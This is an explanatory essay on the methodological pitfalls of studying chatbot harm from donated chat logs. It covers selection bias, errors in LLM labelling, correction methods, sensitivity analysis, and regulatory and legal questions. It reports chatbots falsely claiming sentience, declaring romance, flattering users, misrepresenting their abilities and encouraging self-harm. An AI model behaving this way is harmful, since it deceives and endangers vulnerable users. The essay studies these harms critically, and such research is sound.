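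Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because the arrows from the behaviour and from length meet, or collide, at the decision to donate. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, proved that when two features are unrelated in the population, their odds ratio in the sample depends only on the four selection rates:

odds ratio = (rate with both × rate with neither) / (rate with behaviour only × rate with length only)

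Other donation patterns therefore give other answers from the same population.

| What prompts people to donate | Neither | Behaviour only | Length only | Both | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the combination | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4% | 10 |
| Each feature multiplies the chance | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% | 4% | 1 |
| Either feature is enough | 0.1% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.05 |

In the second row, a declaration makes donation ten times as likely regardless of conversation length, so the odds ratio stays at 1 even though the sample is far from representative. The third row resembles an example that Nguyen and colleagues borrow, in which some party guests get a fever from tainted sandwiches and others from flu. Among the feverish guests, those who avoided the sandwiches must have had flu, so the two causes look negatively related.

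The first row probably best describes a support group for people harmed by chatbots, because long, affectionate conversations are more likely to do harm than long conversations about tax. This is a guess, since nobody has measured the donation rates. A newspaper that asked readers for their strangest chatbot experiences might be closer to the third row.

The same bias affects regressions that treat length as a number. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, showed that selection shifts the regression coefficient by the strength of the interaction times the variance of the outcome. Suppose length doesn't affect the chance of donating an ordinary conversation, but each doubling of length doubles the chance when the chatbot has declared love. If the natural logarithm of length follows a bell curve with a standard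 deviation of 0.83, selection alone will make donated conversations with a declaration typically twice as long as those without one.

Weighting the donated logs to match the population can fail too. If each weight is one factor for the behaviour multiplied by another for length, the odds ratio in the first table stays at exactly 10. Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that researchers often use weighting models without interactions, which don't adequately correct the bias. Correct weights would require the donation rate for each of the four combinations of behaviour and length, and working out those rates requires information about conversations that nobody donated.

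### One conversation or a whole account

Five of the 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues supplied only one conversation each. These conversations ran from 125 to 1,302 messages, far longer than most in the data set, so each donor probably picked the one that mattered to them. The five conversations contain less than 1 per cent of the messages, so they have limited influence on the length regression.

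Most of the others supplied many conversations, which reduces the problem. In a simple example, everyone has the same habits. Each conversation has a 10 per cent chance of being long and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of containing a declaration, and people donate their whole account if at least one conversation has both. With 20 conversations per account, the odds ratio in the donated logs is about 5.8. With 250, roughly the average in Moore and colleagues' sample, it falls to 1.1, because the conversation that prompted the donation is one of hundreds.

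But real people have different habits, so the donation table applies to people as well as to conversations. If people who both talk at length and flirt with chatbots are especially likely to donate, the two habits will be correlated in the sample. Comparing conversations by the same person removes that part of the bias.

The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, eight logs in other languages, and some files that were hard to parse. Journalists referred some participants. Every participant treated the chatbot as a person at some point, but we have no logs from heavy users who came to no harm, so we can't tell whether this sets the participants apart.

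### Missing conversations and divided threads

Even a complete export lacks whatever the user has deleted. If people delete half of their short conversations that contain a declaration, perhaps out of embarrassment, and keep everything else, the odds ratio between the behaviour and length doubles. If they instead delete long romantic conversations, perhaps after a break with the chatbot, the odds ratio falls. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that chat logs often do not contain a user's full history.

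Splitting a relationship across several threads also hides its length. One participant had the chatbot write a message meant to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. Several others devised rituals to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. A relationship that ran for 600 messages could appear in the logs as six conversations of 100. If devoted users do this more than others, romantic exchanges will look shorter in the logs than they were. An analyst with time stamps can check the result by repeating the analysis with daily sessions instead of threads.

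Long conversations also dominate any analysis that has one row per message. The longest one in the Stanford logs counts as much as 362 conversations of median length. An analyst could instead give every conversation, or every person, the same total weight. These choices suit different questions, and a result that appears under only one of them mostly describes the heaviest users.

### Public collections and company records

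Public collections don't recruit people because they were harmed, but they have other selection problems. WildChat contains many templates and is missing toxic conversations. Its users also agreed to have their chats published in return for free access, which might discourage anyone planning to confide in a chatbot for months. People who visit sites that compare models often go there to test them. Users of companion apps may hardly appear in such data, so we could learn little about them from a weak link between declarations and conversation length.

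Company records would add the conversations that nobody donates, including the short, dull and harmless ones. They could also include hidden instructions, the model version behind each reply, and return visits. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful events and borderline cases with independent researchers. Those records would help identify warning signs, but a collection built only from such cases would again be selected for harm.

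At the rate OpenAI estimates, a simple random sample of 100,000 users would include only about 70 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A company could instead release every flagged account and a random one in a thousand of the rest, along with the sampling rates so that researchers could weight the accounts to represent all users. Loneliness would still confound the results as much as it does with data from other sources.

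### How well did the model label the messages?

Moore and colleagues checked 560 of the model's labels. For each code, they took ten messages that the model had marked as matching and ten at random, and three people judged each message without seeing the model's label.

The model agreed with the human majority 77.9 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa removes it:

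kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here was about 49 per cent, which gives a kappa of 0.566, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, scoring 0.613 on a related measure for three raters.

The model mostly erred by applying labels too often. It gave 116 labels that the human majority rejected and missed only 8 that the majority would have given. In the randomly chosen half, which better represents the logs, kappa was 0.448, and people confirmed only 19 of the model's 49 positive labels.

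These totals combine very good labels with very poor ones.

| What the chatbot's message does | Model's positive labels that people confirmed | Kappa, model and human majority | Kappa among the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses romantic interest | 11 of 12 | 0.898 | 0.600 |
| Claims or implies sentience | 13 of 14 | 0.886 | 0.792 |
| Misrepresents its abilities | 5 of 14 | 0.250 | 0.384 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 4 of 13 | 0.237 | 0.167 |
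| Expresses platonic affinity | 1 of 6 | 0.028 | 0.111 |

(The paper's discussion gives 0.08 for misrepresented abilities, but the counts in its appendix produce 0.25.)

The labels for romance and sentience are therefore the most trustworthy of these five. Misrepresented abilities and grand significance were also among the codes most strongly linked to length, but those two results are hard to interpret because even the human raters disagreed so much. Some of the disagreements may be due to rater error. Two of the three raters decided that a chatbot had not misrepresented its abilities when it wrote "I feel your feet on the Earth", but the researchers later thought that it probably had.

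Each row of the table is based on only 20 messages. The model matched the majority on 19 of the 20 for romantic interest, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy on messages chosen this way is about 75 to almost 100 per cent. Twenty messages are also too few to show whether the model makes more mistakes in long conversations than in short ones, which matters more for the length result than its overall accuracy.

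### When errors weaken a link and when they create one

If the errors have nothing to do with length, they usually weaken the estimate. The group labelled as showing the behaviour then contains ordinary messages, which makes it more like the other group:

measured difference = true difference × (share of positive labels that are right − share of negative labels that are wrong)

If conversations continued twice as long after a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, but only 5 in 14 positive labels were right and no negative ones were wrong, a regression on the logarithm of length would give a ratio of about 1.3 instead of 2. Label errors do not always shrink estimates in this way when labels also serve as controls, as in the model of delusional messages fitted by Mehta and colleagues, which treats every label as correct.

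Labelling errors that do depend on conversation length can produce a link where none exists. In an invented set of logs, 5 per cent of chatbot messages are romantic in both short and long conversations, and the labelling model finds them all. But it also labels some friendly messages as romantic, and these make up 1 per cent of messages in short conversations and 6 per cent in long ones. This could happen if the model labels "I'm here" as romantic when it follows affectionate messages. The labelled share is then 6 per cent in short conversations and 11 per cent in long ones, so romance seems nearly twice as common in long conversations. With equal numbers of messages from short and long conversations, kappa is 0.72, well above the Stanford study's overall figure.

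Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a real case of this in 1.25 million comments on news sites. Human ratings showed toxicity falling slightly as comment threads got deeper, by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply, while labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 showed it rising by 0.93 points. The model tended to mistake the word "you" for hostility, and deeper replies address other people more often. It flagged 12 per cent of harmless comments without "you" and 51 per cent of those that used it four or more times. Changing "you" to "they" throughout a sample of the comments removed two-thirds of the false rise.

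The word caused no such problem in a set of 5,784 conversations between people and chatbots. The share of unsafe messages there rose by 1.02 points per turn according to the human labels, and by about half that according to Haiku's. So a labelling model can understate a real trend in chatbot conversations as well as produce a false one elsewhere. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) groups the wrong conclusions that labelling errors can cause into false findings, missed findings and findings with the wrong sign.

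A high kappa does little to prevent a false trend. Yue and Vance proved that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 on the news comments could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on where its few errors occurred. The textbook correction divides the trend by the labeller's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which assumes that errors are spread evenly. It enlarged Haiku's false rise from 0.93 to 2.02.

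Relabelling the messages with a second model is an inexpensive check. It can reveal labelling bias because different models can bias a result by different amounts and in different directions (*Benchmark Illusion*, 2026). However, both models might make the same mistake. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends combining labels from several models and prompts, which reduces random error but can't remove an error they all make.

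### Correcting many labels with a few

A more reliable solution is to have people label a random sample of messages and use their labels to correct the model's figures. Suppose the invented logs contain 100,000 messages from short conversations and 100,000 from long ones, and people check 1,000 of each. In the short conversations, the model labels 60 of the checked messages as romantic and people label 50, so the analyst subtracts 1 percentage point from the model's figure of 6 per cent. In the long ones, the counts are 110 and 50, so the analyst subtracts 6 points from 11 per cent. Both corrected figures are 5 per cent, which removes the false link between conversation length and romantic messages.

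The basic form of prediction-powered inference takes the average of all the machine labels and adds the average difference between human and machine labels (human minus machine) in the checked sample. The correction works even though the model's errors depend on length, because the checked sample contains those errors too.

With a poor labeller, it can be less precise than ignoring the machine labels altogether. In the long conversations, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and the 1,000 human labels on their own would give 1.4. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced a method that avoids this, called design-based supervised learning. It first learns from the checked messages how likely a human "yes" is, given the machine label and other information. It then calculates a corrected value for every message:

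corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the predicted chance of a human "yes", Y is the human label, R is 1 if someone checked the message and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the message was chosen for checking. In the long conversations, a positive machine label is right 5 times in 11, so g is about 0.45 for messages the machine labelled positive and 0 for the rest. The margin of error falls to about 1 point, as if people had checked 1,740 messages instead of 1,000.

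The researchers must choose the messages for checking at random, giving each a known, nonzero probability of selection. The method is then valid in large samples even when the machine labels are badly biased. Even accurate labels need correction. In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations, the uncorrected labels were 90 per cent accurate, but the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time.

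Egami and colleagues developed the method mainly for labels used as outcomes. The length regression instead uses the label to predict length, but the same idea applies. A yes-or-no label enters that regression only through simple totals, such as the number of romantic messages and the sum of the logged lengths that follow them, and the checked sample can correct each total. The corrected regression would give the same result as one that used human labels throughout, but it would still describe only the people who donated.

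*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied prediction-powered inference to about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference 68.34 per cent of the time, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict when it would agree and used the classifier to filter GPT-5.2's labels.

Yue and Vance's own method, Threadsafe, is closer to what a study of length needs. It selects comments for human labelling that affect the trend most and whose labels are hardest to predict, and it records every comment's chance of selection. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise. In simulated audits with 1,000 to 8,000 labels, its intervals were three-quarters as wide as those from design-based supervised learning.

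*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* suggests hand-labelling 5 to 10 per cent of a collection, which for the Stanford logs would mean at least 19,600 messages. Yue and Vance's result suggests that far fewer might do, although more than 1,000 may be needed because the messages come from 19 people and resemble one another. Even 2,000 labels for each of the two best-measured codes would be manageable. The checkers should fix the number in advance, since stopping as soon as the result looks convincing invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid when labelling stops early.

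All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but three trained raters often disagree. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a correction for the raters' own errors. Ordinary raters label a random sample, and an expert labels a random part of it. The expert's labels are used to correct the raters' labels, which are then used to correct the machine's. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided the raters' labels were informative. The expert can concentrate on messages the raters disagreed on, but must also review some on which they agreed, because raters can all make the same mistake.

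## Which safety claims can this evidence support?

A company can use the correlation between romantic messages and long conversations to decide which conversations to send to a human reviewer, even if it doesn't know why the two go together. A regulator who wants to ban romantic messages needs to know why. People cite chat logs for both purposes, and lawyers quote them in lawsuits.

| Claim | What has to be true | What chat logs can contribute |
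|---|---|---|
| Reviewers should check long romantic conversations | The pattern predicts trouble among the users being checked | A lot, if the logs represent those users |
| Banning romantic messages would reduce overuse | The behaviour increases engagement | Little, without random or near-random variation |
| Session limits would reduce harmful replies | Length, or something a limit removes, produces the behaviour | Some, through replay |
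| The chatbot injured this person | The person would otherwise have escaped the injury | The person's own log, as one piece of evidence among several |
| The company designed the chatbot to hold people's attention | The company intended this | Very little |

### Flagging conversations for review

Moore and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators could use their labelling tool to flag conversations with extended runs of romantic messages or sentience claims. Flagging requires only prediction, so if loneliness causes both the romantic messages and the long conversations, the tool will still identify lonely people.

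But the flag has to work among ordinary users, and serious trouble is rare among them. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a flag caught 80 per cent of them but also picked out 2 per cent of everyone else, then among a million users it would flag 560 of the 700 people with such signs and about 20,000 others. Fewer than 3 in 100 flagged users would have the signs. That may be acceptable if a trained reviewer takes a quick look, but not if the company locks the account.

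The real values of these two percentages can't be calculated from the Stanford logs, because the logs include no heavy users who came to no harm. The tool made mistakes even in these logs, which were chosen for their severity. Two researchers read every message it had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels and 82 of the 133 violent ones. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers acknowledge that privacy concerns could hinder flagging.

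Deciding what to do after a conversation is flagged again raises a causal question. Many participants went through repeated crises while chatting, so Moore and colleagues doubt that hotline numbers work for everyone and suggest that crisis responders could join the chat. Flagging the right conversations doesn't show whether a responder would help more than a phone number.

### Banning romance or limiting length

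Moore and colleagues propose banning sentience claims and romantic or platonic messages. They argue that beliefs about sentience and romance were "upstream of other delusions", and that preventing such messages "could reduce the risk" of delusional spirals. This is a causal claim about delusions, and the "could" is appropriate. That the ban would also reduce overuse is a separate claim, which holds only if such messages increase engagement. Experiments show that emotional pressure can increase engagement, but the closest thing to a declaration of love added only 26 seconds.

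Any ban also needs a definition that people can apply. Trained raters agreed fairly well on romance and sentience but hardly at all on platonic affinity. The paper's examples of platonic affinity include a chatbot writing "I'm proud to have walked this with you", which is similar to what a maths tutor might say.

OpenAI's statement of August 2025 concerns the opposite direction, from long conversations to harmful behaviour. OpenAI said that safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges", which could be true because people in long conversations make harder requests. It also made a causal claim, that safety training may degrade as the back-and-forth grows. It gave no figures and did not define a "long" interaction. Still, the statement deserves some weight because OpenAI had far better access to the model than outsiders did and was admitting a fault, and replay experiments partly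 support it.

This evidence would support session limits only if they removed whatever causes the problem. A new conversation can remove the chatbot's earlier replies, but it doesn't change the user's mood. It can also remove useful information. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts in one chat and asks a practical question in the next may look like any other user.

OpenAI has since tried giving the model short safety summaries of earlier signs of risk. In its follow-up post, OpenAI reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52 per cent in cases of potential harm to others and by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm. So history can make replies worse or better, depending on what it contains, and a rule that limits all history could make some replies worse.

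### California's break reminders

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours of continuing interaction to take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human".

The break reminder can prevent harm only if some minors stop chatting when they see it and stopping is good for them. A legislature may reasonably act without proof of either, but the law is not evidence that the reminders work. The second half of the notice, which says the chatbot is not human, would also not have contradicted the belief that appears in the Stanford logs, because those users knew they were talking to an AI and thought it was conscious.

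According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required reasonable steps to prevent "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally". Enforcing that duty would have meant finding out which strategies increase engagement. The final law dropped the duty but requires reminders, which anyone with a test account can check for.

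From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The law limits the reports to those items. A rise in referrals could result from more distress, better detection or more users, so the reports won't show whether the law is working. Operators' logs could show how many minors leave just before and just after the three-hour reminder.

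### More engagement is not the same as more harm

Even if declarations of love make people talk for longer, the extra conversation might harm nobody. In an invented group of 1,000 users, 900 casual users spend 20 minutes a day with a reserved chatbot or 30 with an affectionate one, and none of them comes to harm. The other 100 are isolated and spend three hours a day with either chatbot, and five of them come to harm whichever one they use. Affection raises average use from 36 to 45 minutes a day without changing the number of people harmed. Someone who knew only that affection increases use and that all those harmed were heavy users might wrongly conclude that affection causes harm by increasing use.

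Harm can also occur without extra use. In 9.9 per cent of cases where Moore and colleagues' participants expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot then encouraged or facilitated self-harm. One such reply could be disastrous even in a four-message conversation. Longer use can also be good for people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list.

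OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fall short of the company's desired behaviour. This figure measures what the chatbot writes, not how its users are doing. Moore and colleagues' data also largely lacked mental health outcomes and diagnoses. To show less harm, a study needs to measure something like users' sleep, loneliness or hospital admissions.

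### Did the chatbot injure this person?

Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, is suing OpenAI over psychological harm, and the parents of Adam Raine are suing it over their son's suicide. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists both suits among the ChatGPT product liability cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October.

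Even a perfect randomised trial would not show whether a chatbot caused a particular plaintiff's harm. Suppose 20 in 10,000 users come to harm with an affectionate chatbot and 10 in 10,000 with a reserved one, a risk ratio of 2. If the affectionate chatbot never protects anyone, exactly half of the 20 people harmed would have been fine with the reserved one. But if it also protects five people whom the reserved chatbot would have harmed, 15 of the 20 would have been fine, because the difference between the totals is still 10. The trial's results would be the same in both situations, so the probability that the plaintiff would have been fine with the reserved chatbot could be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent.

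Some people also have more than one sufficient cause of harm. A chatbot may trigger a crisis that a week without sleep would have caused anyway. Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010), in *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, call this redundant causation. A count of extra cases leaves such people out, even though the chatbot contributed to their harm.

Lawyers therefore need evidence about the individual, such as the chat log, medical history, sleep, medication, and what the person believed before the conversations began. OpenAI says in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that these cases involve "many factors and circumstances". That is surely right, but it doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, since an injury can have several necessary causes.

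The right to sue under California's new law is narrower, since the person suing must have suffered injury "as a result of a violation". If the violation was a missing break reminder, showing that the chatbot caused the injury would not be enough, because the injury might have happened even with the reminder.

### What did the company intend?

Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) in the Brooks case calls the harm "the predictable result of Defendants' deliberate design choices". The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines accuse OpenAI of making choices that put engagement before safety.

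Chat logs can't show why a company built its product as it did. The same conversations could come from a company that wanted more daily visits or from one that trained its model on thumbs-up ratings and got flattery as an unwanted side effect. Evidence of intent comes from emails, test results and launch decisions. One example is the employees' account of how OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update over internal objections. OpenAI's statement that "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention" is also evidence of intent, though OpenAI is an interested party.

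"Predictable" depends on what the company knew or should have known at the time, so a study published in 2026 can't by itself show what was foreseeable in early 2025. The plaintiffs may not have to prove intent. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges negligence and strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, and strict liability generally concerns the product rather than the maker's state of mind.

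### How wrong could an estimate be?

Any causal estimate from ordinary logs could be wrong because of an unmeasured factor. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong that factor would have to be to explain the result. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a version that readers can do themselves with a published confidence interval.

Suppose a study finds that users write 12 more messages after an early declaration of love, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 20. Correcting for bias would move the interval to include zero only if the conversations with a declaration would have been at least 4 messages longer even without it, for reasons the study didn't adjust for. That difference in length is the bracketed term in the identity for potential outcomes.

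The reader still has to judge whether such a gap is plausible, and a large effect can make that judgement look easier than it is. Zhang and Small recall a 1976 study in which terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than those who did not, with an interval from about 100 to 220 days. The study had not accounted for the stage of the disease, and later randomised trials found no effect on survival, even though a hidden difference large enough to explain 100 days had seemed unlikely.

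Sceptics such as the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that genes might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Researchers did eventually find a genetic variant that affects both, but it raised the odds of cancer by a factor of only 1.7. That is too small to explain why smokers in one early study died of lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers.

Moore and colleagues' result resembles the vitamin C study more than the smoking study. A ratio of 2 could appear without any causal effect if romantic conversations would have been twice as long anyway. The regression did not adjust for topic or person, and participants' typical conversation lengths differed by far more than a factor of 2.

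### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a single number for the same purpose. For a risk ratio RR above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose 20 per cent of conversations with an early declaration of love continue past turn 100, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The risk ratio is 2, and the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. Loneliness could explain the whole association only if it were linked to both the declaration and the long conversation by risk ratios of at least 3.4 each, or more weakly to one and more strongly to the other.

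The formula comes from a limit on how much bias a confounder can produce. If U is the ratio linking the confounder to the outcome and V the ratio linking it to the behaviour, then:

largest possible bias = U × V / (U + V − 1)

If loneliness makes a long conversation 3.4 times as likely and is 3.4 times as common where there is a declaration, the bias can reach a factor of 2. If those figures are at most 3 and 2, the bias is at most 6 / 4 = 1.5, and the observed risk ratio of 2 implies a true ratio of at least 2 / 1.5, or 1.33. If confounding of the same strength could also hide part of the effect, the true ratio could be as high as 3. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* describes such bounds as guaranteed to include the true effect, but the guarantee depends on the assumed strengths being right and ignores sampling error.

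A confounder as strong as the E-value doesn't necessarily explain the result. If 34 per cent of users who received a declaration were lonely, compared with 10 per cent of the rest, and loneliness made long conversations 3.4 times as likely, loneliness alone would produce a risk ratio of only about 1.5. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend giving the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If the interval began at 1.2, that E-value would be 1.7, so a much weaker confounder could move the interval to include 1.

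Moore and colleagues' "more than twice as long" is the wrong kind of ratio for the formula, so the 3.4 it would give should not be reported. VanderWeele and Ding allow a ratio of average counts in place of a risk ratio, so message counts could be used in principle. But the published ratio compares averages of logarithms, and it compares whole conversations rather than what happens after a message.

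Using a different kind of average would not fix the second problem. The 1,000 invented conversations used earlier to test the regression gave a ratio of 3.3 on an ordinary average, even though the behaviour had no effect. The E-value for 3.3 is about 6, which would look like strong evidence.

Analysts can use the E-value properly by choosing a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a conversation that has reached turn 10 continues past turn 30. A hazard ratio needs to be converted first, because leaving a conversation is a common event. With VanderWeele and Ding's approximation, a hazard ratio of 0.5 has an E-value of about 2.6, compared with 3.4 without the conversion.

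Critics doubt that E-values help. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* argues that the E-value increases almost linearly with the effect estimate, so it adds no information, and that calculating it automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think about confounding. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) found that few papers using E-values concluded that confounding threatened their results, although the E-values in those few papers overlapped with the E-values in the rest.

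VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, accept that the E-value only transforms the estimate, but say that the same is often true of p-values and that few people can do the conversion in their heads. They also warn that if researchers know of several strong confounders they haven't measured, it is perhaps time to "leave that study data alone". In chat logs, loneliness, topic and model version could easily be three such confounders. The E-value also doesn't account for mislabelled messages or for who donated their logs.

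### Testing for an effect that cannot exist

A negative control can show that an analysis is finding effects where there are none. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) require a control outcome that the behaviour does not affect but that is subject to the same biases as the real outcome.

When a chatbot declares love to a user for the first time, the length of the user's previous conversation is a good check on whether the declaration lengthened the current one. A declaration on Thursday can't have lengthened a conversation on Tuesday, but long-standing loneliness would affect both. Suppose conversations with a first declaration are twice as long as other people's, and those users' previous conversations were already 1.8 times as long. Then most of the difference in length existed before the declaration. A ratio near 1 for the previous conversations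 would count against stable differences between people, but it wouldn't rule out a recent cause, such as a break-up on Wednesday.

Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what counts as a null result, for example a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1. Otherwise an analyst who wants to keep the main finding can dismiss 1.3 as close enough to 1. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* adds that a test can fail because of selection or measurement error instead of confounding, and can pass because two opposing biases cancel out.

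### Should anyone act before the causes are known?

One side argues that these behaviours are objectionable in themselves and easy to remove. A chatbot has no good grounds for saying it is conscious, and someone who believes it may make serious decisions as a result. On this view, waiting for a trial exposes more people to these behaviours, and the ban would be justified even if it didn't shorten conversations.

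The other side argues that a rule based on a mistaken cause will be useless or harmful. If a company makes its chatbot colder, lonely users might move to an app with fewer safeguards while the company claims to have solved the problem. Some people also value these exchanges. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that many people form connections with chatbots without the harm their participants suffered, and that romantic chats could have safe uses such as fiction, but note that one of their participants began with fiction and came to believe in the character. This case shows that such a shift can happen, but because the sample was chosen for harm, it can't show how often.

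It is hard to tell what users value, even in the harmful cases. One participant, who had accepted that the chatbot was "just an AI", still wrote that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Readers will disagree about whether this shows a friendship worth respecting or is part of the harm.

A rule is worth adopting when the chance that the behaviour causes harm, multiplied by the harm the rule would then prevent, exceeds the harm the rule itself does. If the preventable harm is twenty times the harm the rule does, the chance has to be above 5 per cent, but if it is only twice as large, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. Two people who read the logs in the same way can therefore disagree about a ban because one of them thinks users lose almost nothing when an affectionate chatbot is taken away. Some Replika users grieved after the company removed erotic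 roleplay, which suggests that the loss can be serious for some people.

The case for acting early is strongest for unprompted claims of sentience in general-purpose chatbots. Few people who open ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet want it to make such claims, so they would lose very little from a ban. The case is weaker for romantic fiction that an adult has asked for, because a ban would take away something the user wants and the evidence of harm comes from a few severe cases. Mandatory break reminders would also take little from users, but they are a mild remedy, and the opponents of California's law included child protection groups as well as parts of the technology industry, according to SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025).
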